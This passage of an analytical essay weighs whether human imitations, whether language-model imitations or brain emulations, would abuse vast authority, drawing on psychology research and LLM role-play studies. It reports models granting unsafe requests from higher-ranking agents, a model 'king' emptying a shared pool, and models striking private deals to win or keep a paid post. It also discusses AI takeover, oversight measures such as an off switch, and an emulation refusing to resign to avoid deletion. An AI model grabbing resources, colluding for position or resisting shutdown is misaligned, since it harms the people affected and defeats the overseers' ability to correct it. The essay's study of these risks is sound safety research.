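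| Hormones | Absent, unless builders add a simulated body | Absent, though the training data come from people who had them |
| Dependence on others | Mostly absent, but remembered | Mostly absent, perhaps simulated |
| Fear of penalties | Copied, though many human penalties no longer apply | Simulated |
| Beliefs about one's role | Copied | Simulated |

Sabey's meta-analysis suggests that power may change behavior mainly through emotion. A learned imitation can easily write that it is proud of its promotion, but its conduct would change only if something in the model had the effect that pride has in a person, such as making a risky plan look safer. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) describes a task in which a language model plays a person from a 2,000-word description and recalls an incident in which it had no control. The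 model has no such incident to recall, so it has to make one up. Activation steering, the alternative in the title, changes the numbers inside the model directly, so any effect on its later answers could not come from the wording of an invented story.

One result hints that some emotional causes of human behavior do not carry over to a human imitation. People often persist with a failing project because they have already spent money on it, and past spending raises their rate of continuing by about 35 percentage points. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) found almost no such tendency in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. Bose suggests that pride and anticipated regret may have no counterpart in the model. But the instructions also stated that continuing had poor prospects, and the model may simply have been responding to that statement.

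The builders of an emulation would have to decide which hormone levels to simulate, since a scanned brain has no glands. If Bendahan and colleagues are right that testosterone makes leaders more prone to selfish choices as their power grows, the testosterone level the builders choose could affect how selfishly the emulation acts as head of an institution.

How much someone depends on other people is determined more by their situation than by their mind. A manager who insults her staff may eat lunch alone and get no help when she needs it. An imitation doesn't need food or wages, but it does need the people who run its computers. Magee and Smith's social distance theory implies that an emulation would grow more distant from its staff than a human boss would, while staying attentive to its engineers. A learned imitation might keep writing as though it needed its colleagues, because the people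 in its training data needed theirs.

Beliefs about a role should carry over most easily, because people express them in words. A model trained on thousands of descriptions of directors learns what people expect a director to do, but those expectations may be wrong.

### The proverb and the conduct

A learned imitation is trained on the emails, minutes and reports of many people with ordinary power, and on a great many novels, films and histories in which power corrupts. Its training data contains almost no examples of an ordinary, decent person with vast authority, so if its builders give it such authority, it may behave like the corrupted people in those works.

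A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that a share w of the relevant training text records real conduct, with abuse in a proportion r of cases, and that the rest is stories, with abuse in a proportion s. A model that imitates the whole mixture will abuse power at the rate

w·r + (1 − w)·s

Suppose the rate of bad conduct is 5% in text that records real conduct (r = 0.05) and 60% in other text (s = 0.6). For a branch manager, where 90% of the text might record real conduct, the imitation's rate of bad conduct is 10.5%. For an absolute ruler, where perhaps 10% does, it is 54.5%. The rate is about five times as high for the ruler, even though the calculation assumes that real people behave no worse when they gain power.

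The records of real conduct are skewed too. Newspapers report on a mayor who steals, but seldom on one who approves a drainage contract correctly. Officials' own speeches and memoirs are skewed toward good conduct, so an imitation could also turn out better behaved than the people it copies.

The training data also includes psychology papers, which describe famous experiments and their expected results. Bose tested how this affects models using Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the real participant answers. About a third of people go along with the group. When the instructions didn't name the experiment, gpt-oss-120B never conformed. When they said it was taking part in a replication of Asch, it conformed 83% of the time, sometimes stating the right answer before giving the group's. With unfamiliar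 symbols in place of lines, it still conformed 39% of the time when the experiment was named. But two Llama models from Meta hardly conformed in either case.

*I Want to Break Free!* (2024) had language models play guards and prisoners in 2,000 conversations inspired by Zimbardo's Stanford prison experiment. Most outsiders could guess Zimbardo's hypothesis from his procedure alone, and a model trained on accounts of the experiment has even more to go on. If a model playing a guard becomes abusive, it may only be repeating what those accounts describe.

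But a model that can identify an experiment may still not reproduce its results. According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), two models usually identified the trust game, in which one player sends money to another who may return some of it, but didn't play it as people do. Across the benchmark, models did worst on the best-known experiments. Perhaps they have learned the main result but not how much people's choices vary around it.

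Findings that failed to replicate can be used to test whether an imitation has learned how people behave with power or only what has been written about it. An imitation that shows the large effect reported in the original restaurant experiment has learned the literature, while one that shows almost no effect, as people did in the much larger replication, may have learned something about how people behave.

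### Assistants playing roles

The behavior of the language models in these studies is partial evidence about a human imitation. Developers first train a base model to predict text, most of it written by people. They then train it further to be a helpful assistant, not to imitate anyone faithfully. Researchers tell this assistant to act as a school principal or a king.

Post-training makes language models less like people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how well models predicted about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Models trained to follow instructions predicted the responses less accurately than the base models they came from (d = 0.11), and models trained to reason step by step did even worse (d = 0.14). Across successive generations of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese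 company Alibaba, the gap for instruction-trained models grew from 0.02 to 0.16. Telling a model a participant's age, education and questionnaire answers barely helped it predict that person's responses.

Further training can also make a model more human-like. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments, predicted people's behavior better than its base model did, even on tasks it had not seen (d = 0.28). But in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found that when small changes in wording greatly changed a question's meaning, models' answers, including Centaur's, diverged from people's. A promotion is a similar kind of change, because it alters a few words in a job description but greatly changes what the holder can do.

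### Conversations between unequal agents

The nearest study to the subject is Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* They had six models hold conversations in 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher, bishop and priest, or head chef and sous chef. The same model played both parts, with about ten pairs of detailed characters for each pair of roles. The researchers looked for four effects known from research on people:

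- Pronoun use: leaders say "we" more and "I" less than others do.
- Language coordination: people adopt the style of the person they are talking to, especially if that person ranks higher.
- Authority bias: people find the same argument more persuasive from someone of higher rank.
- Harmful compliance: people carry out harmful requests from an authority, as in Stanley Milgram's experiments with electric shocks.

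The table gives results for three of the effects. The pronoun columns show the higher-ranking speaker's pronoun use minus the lower-ranking speaker's, in percentage points of all words spoken. The other columns show how often each speaker persuaded the partner, or got the partner to grant an unsafe request.

| Model | "I" words | "We" words | Persuasion: higher / lower | Unsafe requests: higher / lower |
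|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | -0.06 | 0.16 | 26.6% / 20.5% | 9.0% / 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | -0.09 | 0.17 | 18.5% / 16.9% | 7.9% / 5.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.00 | -0.01 | 30.9% / 25.0% | 11.5% / 8.1% |
| Phi | 0.01 | 0.04 | 24.7% / 18.3% | 8.7% / 6.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | -0.66 | 0.72 | 23.2% / 19.5% | 9.8% / 6.1% |
| GPT-5 | -0.38 | 0.56 | 18.2% / 15.7% | 7.4% / 5.2% |

The pronoun effect was clear in the two GPT models, slight in the Llama models and missing in the others. To measure language coordination, the researchers took eight kinds of word, such as articles and prepositions, and counted how many each speaker used at a rate closer to their partner's usual rate than to their own. In the Llama, Qwen and Phi models, both speakers scored six or seven, and the lower-ranking speaker did not score reliably higher. In the GPT models, speakers scored about four, roughly what chance would produce.

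Higher-ranking speakers were more persuasive in every model, and got more unsafe requests granted. The gaps are a few percentage points, and their exact size is uncertain. GPT-5 judged the outcomes, and human annotators agreed with it on only about four fifths of a sample. The paper also gives the gap in unsafe requests granted for Qwen 2.5 7B as 3.4 points in one place and 1.8 in another.

Authority bias and harmful compliance are mainly about how people treat someone above them. Only the pronoun result is directly about how the higher-ranking speaker behaves, and a principal may say "we" because principals speak for a school. No speaker controlled anything the other needed, so the study can't show whether power would make a model callous or selfish.

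The effects were also easy to remove in GPT-5. When the instructions described harmful compliance and told the model to avoid it, GPT-5 granted at most 0.3% of unsafe requests, regardless of who asked. Milgram's participants could hardly have stopped deferring that easily. Vijjini and colleagues think that authority bias and harmful compliance come mostly from the first stage of training, because two kinds of later training gave similar results, but they would have needed to test a base model to show this.

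### Status without control

In a Columbia University master's thesis, *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) studied status rather than power. Two models each rated how positive a film review was, from 0 to 1. Each was then shown the other's credentials and both ratings, and could revise its own. Barkett counted how often each model moved toward its partner's rating, in about 500 trials per condition. One model was always GPT-4.1-nano, and its partner was either another copy of GPT-4.1-nano or the older, weaker GPT-3.5-turbo.

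| Partner and labels | GPT-4.1-nano moved | Partner moved |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, equal standing | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| Same model, partner junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| Weaker model, equal standing | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| Weaker model, partner junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| Weaker model, partner senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

Unlike most experiments on people, this one included a condition of equal standing, so it can separate the effect of high status from that of low status. Between identical models, being the "senior expert and team leader" reduced movement by 18 points and being the "junior trainee" increased it by 15, compared with equal standing. High and low status contributed about equally to the gap. But the labels described expertise at the task, and it is sensible to give an expert's rating more weight.

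Barkett concludes that real differences in ability outweigh labels, because GPT-3.5-turbo changed its rating so often whatever its title. The table doesn't support this well. When the two models had equal standing, GPT-4.1-nano changed its rating almost as often as its weaker partner, which a difference in ability can't explain. A more likely reason is that two copies of one model often give the same rating, so they have no disagreement to resolve. GPT-3.5-turbo may also simply be unaffected by titles.

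### Control over a shared pool

A few studies do give models control over what others receive. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapts an experiment in which four players share a pool of $120. Each round, three "peasants" may take up to $30 each, and then a "king" may take as much of the rest as he likes. Whatever remains doubles before the next round, up to $120, but if the pool falls below $12, it is lost permanently. In a version with four equal players, five of the six models that Borah reports in most detail sustained the pool for all 12 rounds in every run. With a king, only GPT-4o did. GPT-4o-mini's king took nearly everything in the first round.

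The word "king" might have called up stories about greedy kings, so Borah repeated the game with two models and called the players "Agent A" and "Agent D". The results were much the same, with GPT-4o-mini still emptying the pool at once and GPT-4o still preserving it. This is some evidence against the proverb as the explanation, at least in these two models, and it suggests that the opportunity itself mattered.

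Borah also compares the models with human kings and finds GPT-4o closest, taking $17.40 in the first round against a human average of $18.16. This comparison is unreliable because the humans played only once, while the models knew that more rounds were coming and had a reason to hold back. A human king earned the most by taking everything, since each $3 he took paid him $1 and reduced his share of what remained by 75 cents. Borah's figures for the human players also can't all be right, because Borah reports that the peasants left $13.41 in the pool, but the rules guarantee that at least $30 remains.

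Models can also be more generous than people. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) reports that models tended toward equal splits and gave away more than people do, with Grok, Gemini and Llama often handing over most of the money. The choice in this game is almost entirely about fairness, and assistants may have learned to be generous in such choices. The effect of controlling others' money evidently varies in models, as it does in people.

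In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model decide how much to pay into a common fund, in some versions under a manager who could fine or reward them. Grok 3 contributed in 16% of cases without a manager and 100% with one. The researchers attribute the increase to enforcement, but the groups with a manager could also exchange messages, and in a separate test messages alone raised Grok's rate to 95%. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether models respond to penalties as a frightened person would.

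Their finding on pay is clearer. When the manager's job came with a salary, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began making private deals to win or keep it. Claude and Qwen made such deals even without a salary, and GPT-4o never made any. The leaders Bendahan and colleagues studied also behaved worse when they had more to gain.

### Simulated psychology experiments

If language models reproduced psychology experiments accurately, researchers could use them to test how a simulated person behaves when given a position of power. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 experiments from psychology and management with three models. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, but the rate was lower in studies of race, gender and ethics. The effects were two to three times as large in the models as in humans. When the original study had found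 no significant effect, the models produced one 68% to 83% of the time.

Part of the exaggeration probably comes from how little models' answers vary. Halving the spread of individual answers doubles an effect size if the gap between the averages stays the same. Wong and Maier, in *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, gave models varied personalities and backgrounds, which made the variance of their answers 2.4 times as large. With the same gap, that would shrink an effect size by about a third.

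Studies disagree on whether models reproduce findings that failed to replicate in people. Wong and Maier used Many Labs 2, a large replication project separate from the one that repeated the restaurant experiment. In their pilot, models with varied personalities agreed with the human replication in 56% of the studies that had succeeded and 14% of those that had failed. These percentages match counts of five in nine and one in seven, so a few more studies could change the result. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) tested 14 studies from the same project and found that models mostly did not reproduce the failed findings. Until this is settled, a simulated manager who behaves as a famous experiment predicts is weak evidence that a real one would.

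The most faithful imitations so far copy particular people. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,052 American adults and interviewed each for about two hours. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 used this material to imitate each person. It matched 72.8% of their answers to questions on subjects such as politics, religion and family, compared with 60.4% when given only facts such as age, race and party. When asked again two weeks later, the people themselves gave the same answer 79.5% of the time.

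The interviews and surveys taught the imitations a good deal about what these people believe, but did not help them match people's choices in economic games. The imitations' choices were about as far from the real person's as when the model knew only basic facts, and they stayed closer than people's choices to what would earn the most money. Two of these games are the part of the study closest to holding power, because one player alone decides how much another receives.

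## Extrapolating to authority no individual has held

Even the most faithful current imitations don't reliably copy how a person divides money with someone who has no say, so nobody can learn how an imitation of a decent person would manage a vast institution simply by running the imitation. Any forecast has to rest on argument. The pessimistic argument, from a forum comment quoted in Issawiki's *Human safety problem*, is that people are friendly largely because they need to cooperate with others of similar power, and that this friendliness "often breaks down when the human acquires a lot of power". On this argument, an AI that faithfully imitated typical human friendliness would become unfriendly as it gained power, even if nobody manipulated it and it never improved itself.

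Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Power worsens people's conduct.
2. A human imitation would reproduce this effect.
3. The effect persists or grows when someone has far more power than anyone researchers have studied.
4. The restraints that limit the effect weaken as power grows.

The conclusion is about how the imitation behaves once it holds power, so it would apply equally whether the imitation schemed for its position or a government appointed it.

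### Whether power worsens conduct

The evidence for this premise is much more mixed than LMU Magazine (2026) suggests when it states as settled fact that people who exercise power "think less of others and more of themselves". Power had no significant overall effect on helping in the meta-analysis by Zhu and colleagues, the restaurant experiment on perspective-taking failed with nearly 3,000 people, and Zambian politicians who had held office returned favors more faithfully than those who had narrowly lost. Tost also describes generosity toward completely powerless recipients in bargaining games, which counts against the idea that people are friendly only to those who can retaliate.

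A defender of the argument can more easily support the weaker claim that power worsens some kinds of conduct in some people. For example, leaders with real control over others' pay took more when they had a more lucrative option.

But this weaker premise supports only a weaker conclusion. If a powerful job makes one person in five behave worse, then a forecast about an imitation of one particular woman depends on whether she is one of them. We might not be able to tell from her past honesty, because Bendahan and colleagues did not find that honesty clearly protected leaders from the effect of extra power.

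### Whether an imitation would reproduce the effect

An imitation may lack much of what changes powerful people, such as hormones or pride that drives its choices, which is a good reason to doubt that power would change it in the same way. But it may also lack the causes of restraint, such as guilt, embarrassment and affection for colleagues. An imitation that kept the original's guilt but not her pride would probably govern better than she would, while the reverse would govern worse. Unless its builders know which of these causes they have copied, they can't be sure how it will behave and have no reason to expect it to behave well.

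Comparing the imitation with the original can't fully resolve this uncertainty. Suppose builders make two imitations of a school principal. If put in charge of a national ministry, one would become callous and the other would stay kind. The principal has never run anything larger than a school, so both imitations match every record of her behavior. Nobody can say which imitation is faithful, and even the principal may not know.

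Cold Takes' *AI safety seems hard to measure* describes the same difficulty for AI systems in general and calls it the King Lear problem, after Shakespeare's king, who must decide how much power to give each daughter before he gives up the throne. How someone behaves while you have power over them is a poor guide to how they will behave once they have power over you. A simulated ministry would be a partial test, but only if the imitation believed it was real.

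### Whether the effect keeps growing

*Human safety problem* compares people with AI systems that fail when their circumstances change. A cleaning robot trained in a factory may be dangerous in an office, because nothing in its training prepared it for one. Similarly, an official who has behaved well in charge of forty people has been tested in only a narrow range of situations.

Researchers have also tested only a narrow range of authority. One experiment compared leaders who had one follower with leaders who had three, and in a replication the number made almost no difference. Studies of chief executives and ministers cover authority over more people, but nobody has studied a person who controlled what a billion people received, because no such person has existed.

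An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on what happens outside this range. Suppose that scores on some harmful tendency, such as readiness to use an office for private gain, follow a bell curve, and that anyone more than two standard deviations above the average abuses the office. Among people in charge of ten others, 2.3% would do so.

Now suppose that each tenfold rise in the number of people controlled shifts everyone's tendency upward by 0.3 standard deviations (d = 0.3). After k such steps, the share who abuse their office is

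1 − Φ(2 − 0.3k)

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below z. One step, from ten people to a hundred, raises the share from 2.3% to 4.5%. Eight steps, from ten people to a billion, raise it to about 66%, because the average person is by then past the threshold.

The formula assumes that every step has the same effect. The table compares this with three other assumptions.

| Effect of each tenfold rise | After one step | After two steps | After eight steps |
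|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.3 | 4.5% | 8.1% | 66% |
| 0.3 for two steps, then nothing | 4.5% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| 0.3 at first, then half the previous effect each time | 4.5% | 6.1% | 8.0% |
| 0.3 for two steps, then a fall of 0.1 each time | 4.5% | 8.1% | 2.3% |

Three of these assumed curves would give identical results in a study of people in charge of 10 to 1,000 others, yet they lead to forecasts of 66%, 8.1% and 2.3%. The forecast therefore depends on the assumed curve, and more data from ordinary managers would do little to show which curve is right.

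The number of people someone controls may also be the wrong measure of how strongly power tempts them. A jailer with five prisoners can do more to each of them than a pensions minister can to any of five million pensioners. In the experiments, complete control over one person's pay was enough to make most leaders break their own standards at least once. If temptation depends on how completely someone controls others, the head of a vast institution might be no more tempted than the jailer.

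An evolutionary explanation could in principle suggest the shape of the curve. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, offered such an explanation of corruption. A tribal chief who used his position to take many wives and give his own children more meat would leave more descendants. But nobody would have made him chief if he had announced this plan, and people are not perfect liars. Evolution could therefore have favored young rebels who sincerely believed that the old chiefs were corrupt and that the tribe needed new leadership. Once in charge, such a man would start to find privileges pleasant and feel he deserved them, although he had never planned to seek them.

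If this is right, even an honest volunteer can't tell the builders of an imitation how he would act in power, because his response to having power has never been active. An emulation would copy that response along with the rest of his brain. A learned imitation trained on what he wrote and did before he had power might copy his sincerity without the response.

Yudkowsky himself notes a difficulty with the account. Hunter-gatherer bands tend to be fairly egalitarian, so they may have had few chiefs of this kind. Another objection is that Hitler and Stalin seem to have used their power mostly to gain more power and hurt supposed enemies, with little of the personal indulgence the account predicts.

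Even if the account is correct, we can't use it to choose between the rows of the table. A response that evolved in small bands might already be at full strength in someone with fifty subordinates, since no one in those bands ruled a million people. Or it might overshoot, as a taste for sugar that was useful when sugar was scarce leads people to eat too much now that it is plentiful.

The last row, in which conduct eventually improves, also has some support. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a 2025 essay by Tom Davidson, points out that people often behave badly because they gain something from it. Someone who already led the world, with advanced technology and plenty of everything, would have less reason to mistreat others. This fits the studies in which insecure managers were more abusive, but it applies only to harm that people do for advantage. A ruler who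 enjoys revenge needs no other reason to take it, and a secure ruler can take it at less risk.

### Whether restraints weaken as power grows

Leaders in experiments took less for themselves when they had to justify their decisions. Such restraints often don't weaken as human offices grow more powerful. A president faces courts, journalists and an organized opposition, while a landlord with three tenants may not have to justify decisions to anyone.

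An imitation could be watched more closely than any president. Its operators could record everything it did and rerun a decision with one detail changed. For example, they could test whether it would still award a contract to the same firm if the owner were not a donor. If it became cruel, they could restore last year's version. Davidson argues that developers can monitor an AI's actions, and even its thinking, much more easily than society can monitor a person's.

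All these measures work only if somebody can still overrule the imitation. *3. Uploading*, an essay on the ethics of emulated people, or "uploads", argues that ordinary law would not ensure this. Societies need an elaborate legal system to restrain even people of ordinary ability, and most crimes less serious than murder still go unsolved in most places. Uploads might run faster than biological people, copy themselves and merge what the copies have learned. The essay concludes that only a legal system run by a trustworthy AI, at least twice as intelligent as the smartest upload, could keep uploads from taking advantage of everyone else. Anyone who had such an AI could reasonably question whether to give an upload the office at all.

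Informal restraints could weaken as well. Rulers have usually needed soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, who could refuse to cooperate. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud argued that once AI can do everything people do at lower cost, citizens become a burden to the state instead of an asset, and activism is their only remaining leverage. A government that restricted their civil liberties might then have an advantage over one that didn't. An imitation in charge of such a state would need little from the people it governed, and social distance theory predicts that people pay less attention to those they don't need.

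The premise is therefore true of only some institutions, and the builders can influence which kind they create. They could keep the budget, the audit office and the off switch out of the imitation's control. The imitation would then have less power than is assumed in the argument, because someone else could take that power away.

This premise also bears on how far the effect of power can grow. If power only frees people from penalties, as one of the three hypotheses holds, their conduct should stop getting worse once no penalties remain. Someone who can do anything to ten people without consequences would then be as ready to mistreat each of them as someone who can do anything to a billion. The second person would cause far more damage only because there are more victims. For people to become even readier to mistreat others as their power grows past that point, power must also change them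 in some other way.

### One imitation in many posts

Human officials differ from one another, while copies of one imitation start out the same, so their risks add up differently. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each official has a 4.5% chance of abusing the post. Among 1,000 independent officials, about 45 will abuse their posts, and the number will nearly always be between 30 and 60. If copies of one imitation with the same 4.5% chance fill all 1,000 posts, there is a 95.5% chance that no post is abused and a 4.5% chance that every post is.

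The expected number of abused posts is 45 in both cases. With human officials, some abuse is practically certain, but about 955 others can notice it, report it and refuse to help. If the imitation is an abuser, however, every official is one too, including the auditor, the judge who hears the appeal and the head of the complaints office.

An institution could reduce this risk by copying several people. If it copies ten independently chosen people and gives each set of copies 100 posts, the chance that at least one of the ten is an abuser is

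1 − 0.955^10 ≈ 37%

The chance that at least six are bad, which would give bad officials most of the posts, is about 1.5 in a million. The institution would be much more likely to have a hundred bad officials, but much less likely to have only bad ones.

This protection works only if the imitations' faults are independent. Ten learned imitations built on the same model may share whatever that model learned from novels about tyrants, and ten people recruited from the same university department may share a blind spot.

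The example also assumes that abuse depends entirely on character. Copies in different posts face different temptations, and a copy that would steal from an unguarded fund may never be in charge of one. If circumstances matter as much as character, the copies would behave less alike than the calculation implies, though still more alike than 1,000 strangers.

Copying also makes faults easier to correct, because an investigator who finds a fault in one copy has probably found it in all of them, and the institution can replace them together. Finding 45 dishonest people among 1,000 requires many separate investigations. But somebody has to be able to investigate, and a copy may be reluctant to report conduct it considers reasonable.

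An institution made up of 1,000 well-behaved copies may still behave badly. Yudkowsky raised this problem in 2018 about the AI researcher Paul Christiano's proposal to build a capable system out of many imitations of people, each working on a small part of a task. If no copy understands what the whole system is doing, no copy can object to it on moral grounds. A clerk who would never knowingly help starve a town may still approve one reduced delivery of grain, and if 1,000 copies of that clerk each approve one, the town may starve.

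### Whether a good imitation would take total control

Cohen and Hutter (2025) are far more hopeful about learned imitations. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, published in AI Magazine, they argue that an advanced imitation would very probably not gain total control over humanity and then cause or allow human extinction. No human has ever gained such control, and very few people who had it would accept extinction, so an AI that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a human and easy to tell apart from one. Since training pushes the model to be indistinguishable from people, they think anyone who predicts such an outcome should explain very carefully how it would happen.

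One critic, who agrees with their conclusion, objects that they mistake a lack of ability for a lack of desire. No human has taken total control because no human has been able to. People have tried to gain as much power as they could, and there are no data on what any of them would have done with the means to rule everyone. An imitation with those means could seize control and still be doing what the person it copies would have done.

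A defender of the paper replied that few people want power on that scale. Someone who receives $10 million usually invests it and looks after their family rather than risking it for a chance at $10 trillion. People also tend to gain power gradually, so a faithful imitation would be wary of gaining it suddenly. People who seek power often want praise, which they could not get if humanity were extinct.

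The critic was not persuaded, and would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted $10 trillion without broad consent from others, assuming they could keep and spend it. He thinks imitations are probably safe for a different reason: they won't have godlike abilities.

The critic is right about the missing data. A record of people who couldn't do something shows little about whether they would have. The reply about money is reasonable for a typical person, but it applies to someone who must take risks to gain more. If an institution hands authority to an imitation, that risk is gone. So is the protection the critic relies on, because the imitation no longer needs unusual abilities to become powerful.

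Both sides believe the argument's remaining claim, that very few people would accept extinction. But a ruler can steal, persecute and start wars without wanting everyone dead. Cohen and Hutter were trying to rule out only extinction, and their argument isn't evidence that an imitation would be a decent minister.

The writer Gwern Branwen imagined an AI that comes to believe it is a character in a story about a superintelligent machine, and takes over the world because the story requires it. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author doesn't know how to take over the real world, so an AI imitating that author would produce only a vague description of a takeover, just as a novelist can describe a cure for cancer without being able to make one.

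This is a good answer about seizing power, but it doesn't work for misusing an office the imitation already holds. Any novelist knows that a corrupt governor can steal from a disaster fund by signing an order that pays his brother's company. If the imitation is governor and continues that story, the order it writes takes effect.

Cohen and Hutter also limit their optimism to systems trained to be as human-like as possible. They see a serious danger in AI systems trained to achieve long-term goals as competently as possible. An institution that started with an imitation and then trained it further to cut waiting times or raise revenue would gradually lose whatever protection their argument offers.

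### Trusting an emulated person with great power

Some writers would trust a copy of the right person. In his 2018 comments on Christiano's proposal, Yudkowsky wrote that an exact imitation of a human would be exactly as well aligned as that human, meaning equally committed to other people's good. He considered Christiano and another researcher, Carl Shulman, reasonably aligned, and was more or less content for them to be given "the keys to the universe" as long as he could expect them to return the keys afterwards.

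This endorsement covers only an exact copy of either of two people he knew of, under a temporary arrangement. In the same comments, he doubted that it would be easy to build an imitation accurate enough to remain a good person under strange conditions. A later participant in the debate thought that progress in language models had weakened this doubt, since inexact imitations now do useful work and broadly share people's views about what they ought to do. But sharing people's views about right and wrong is easier than acting on those views when nobody can object.

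*3. Uploading* takes the opposite view. It argues that having human desires is very different from wanting what is best for other humans, and that nobody would have invented locks if people were naturally aligned with each other. Even a very moral upload with unusual powers might become an autocrat who manages everyone's life in detail. The essay's main evidence is that hardly any autocrats have ruled in their citizens' interests.

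The essay concedes that autocrats may be a biased sample. Most of them fought for the job, and many had to be ruthless to survive long enough to get it. Someone who never sought power and was chosen for her decency has not been through that selection. Their record is weak evidence about her, although it does show what can happen when a selection process fails.

Davidson also relies on selection when he compares a human takeover of the world with an AI takeover. He thinks a person who seized power would probably be unusually narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and might be vengeful or sadistic. Evolution rewarded people for selfishness when they could get away with it, while developers have mostly rewarded AI systems for seeming kind and helpful. He leans toward thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad.

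He gives several reasons for doubt. If an AI seized power, that would show its safety training had failed, and its values could be much stranger than any human's. Future systems may also learn mostly from automated tasks that reward success but not kindness.

A human imitation appointed to office falls between a person who seizes power and an AI assistant. It hasn't shown any wish to seize power, so the worst inferences about people who do don't apply to it. But a faithful copy would have the selfish tendencies that Davidson attributes to evolution, without the training that he thinks makes AI assistants kinder than people. If he is right, builders who want a trustworthy official would have a reason to choose an ordinary assistant over a perfect copy of a person.

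Another weak point in the case for trust is the expectation that the emulation will give up its authority. *3. Uploading* observes that dictators almost never retire, because someone who has made many enemies is no longer safe without power. An emulation might sincerely promise to resign after ten years, then find in the ninth that its successors intended to delete it.

In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky describes writing an account of a reporter who had treated him unfairly. When he realized that he could tell only his side and nobody would stop him, he felt a surge of pleasure. He recognized it as the temptation of power and waited it out, and it passed within minutes. He concluded that people can beat the temptation, but that those who do should look for ways to avoid seizing power rather than decide they are fit to rule. The anecdote concerns one person and one small temptation, so it can't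 show what he would have done after years of temptations that nobody else found out about.

Builders might instead try to leave some human traits out of the copy. One commenter suggested that anyone who can make a virtual human can probably make one without envy or the drive for status, and that this should help somewhat. The same commenter later worried that social emotions may depend on one another, so that removing the unpleasant ones would damage the rest.

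Steven Byrnes, who explores how to give an AI human social motives in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, thinks that a single innate drive for approval leads people both to seek status and to follow norms and avoid blame. If he is right, an emulation without that drive might not want admiration, but it might also not care whether anyone thought it had behaved disgracefully. It would also no longer be a faithful copy, so the original person's good record would be weaker evidence about how it would act.

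A gentler approach is to leave the mind alone and control its surroundings. Builders could house an emulation in a familiar virtual town with other emulated people, to protect it from strange situations and from people who wanted to manipulate it. They might also hide how many lives its decisions affected. Wei and Jiao found that feeling powerful accounts for most of the link between position and boldness, so an emulated official who didn't know her own importance might stay modest. But she would miss the reminders of other people's dependence that, on Tost's account, make powerful people feel responsible, and she could hardly weigh the interests of a billion people without knowing they existed.
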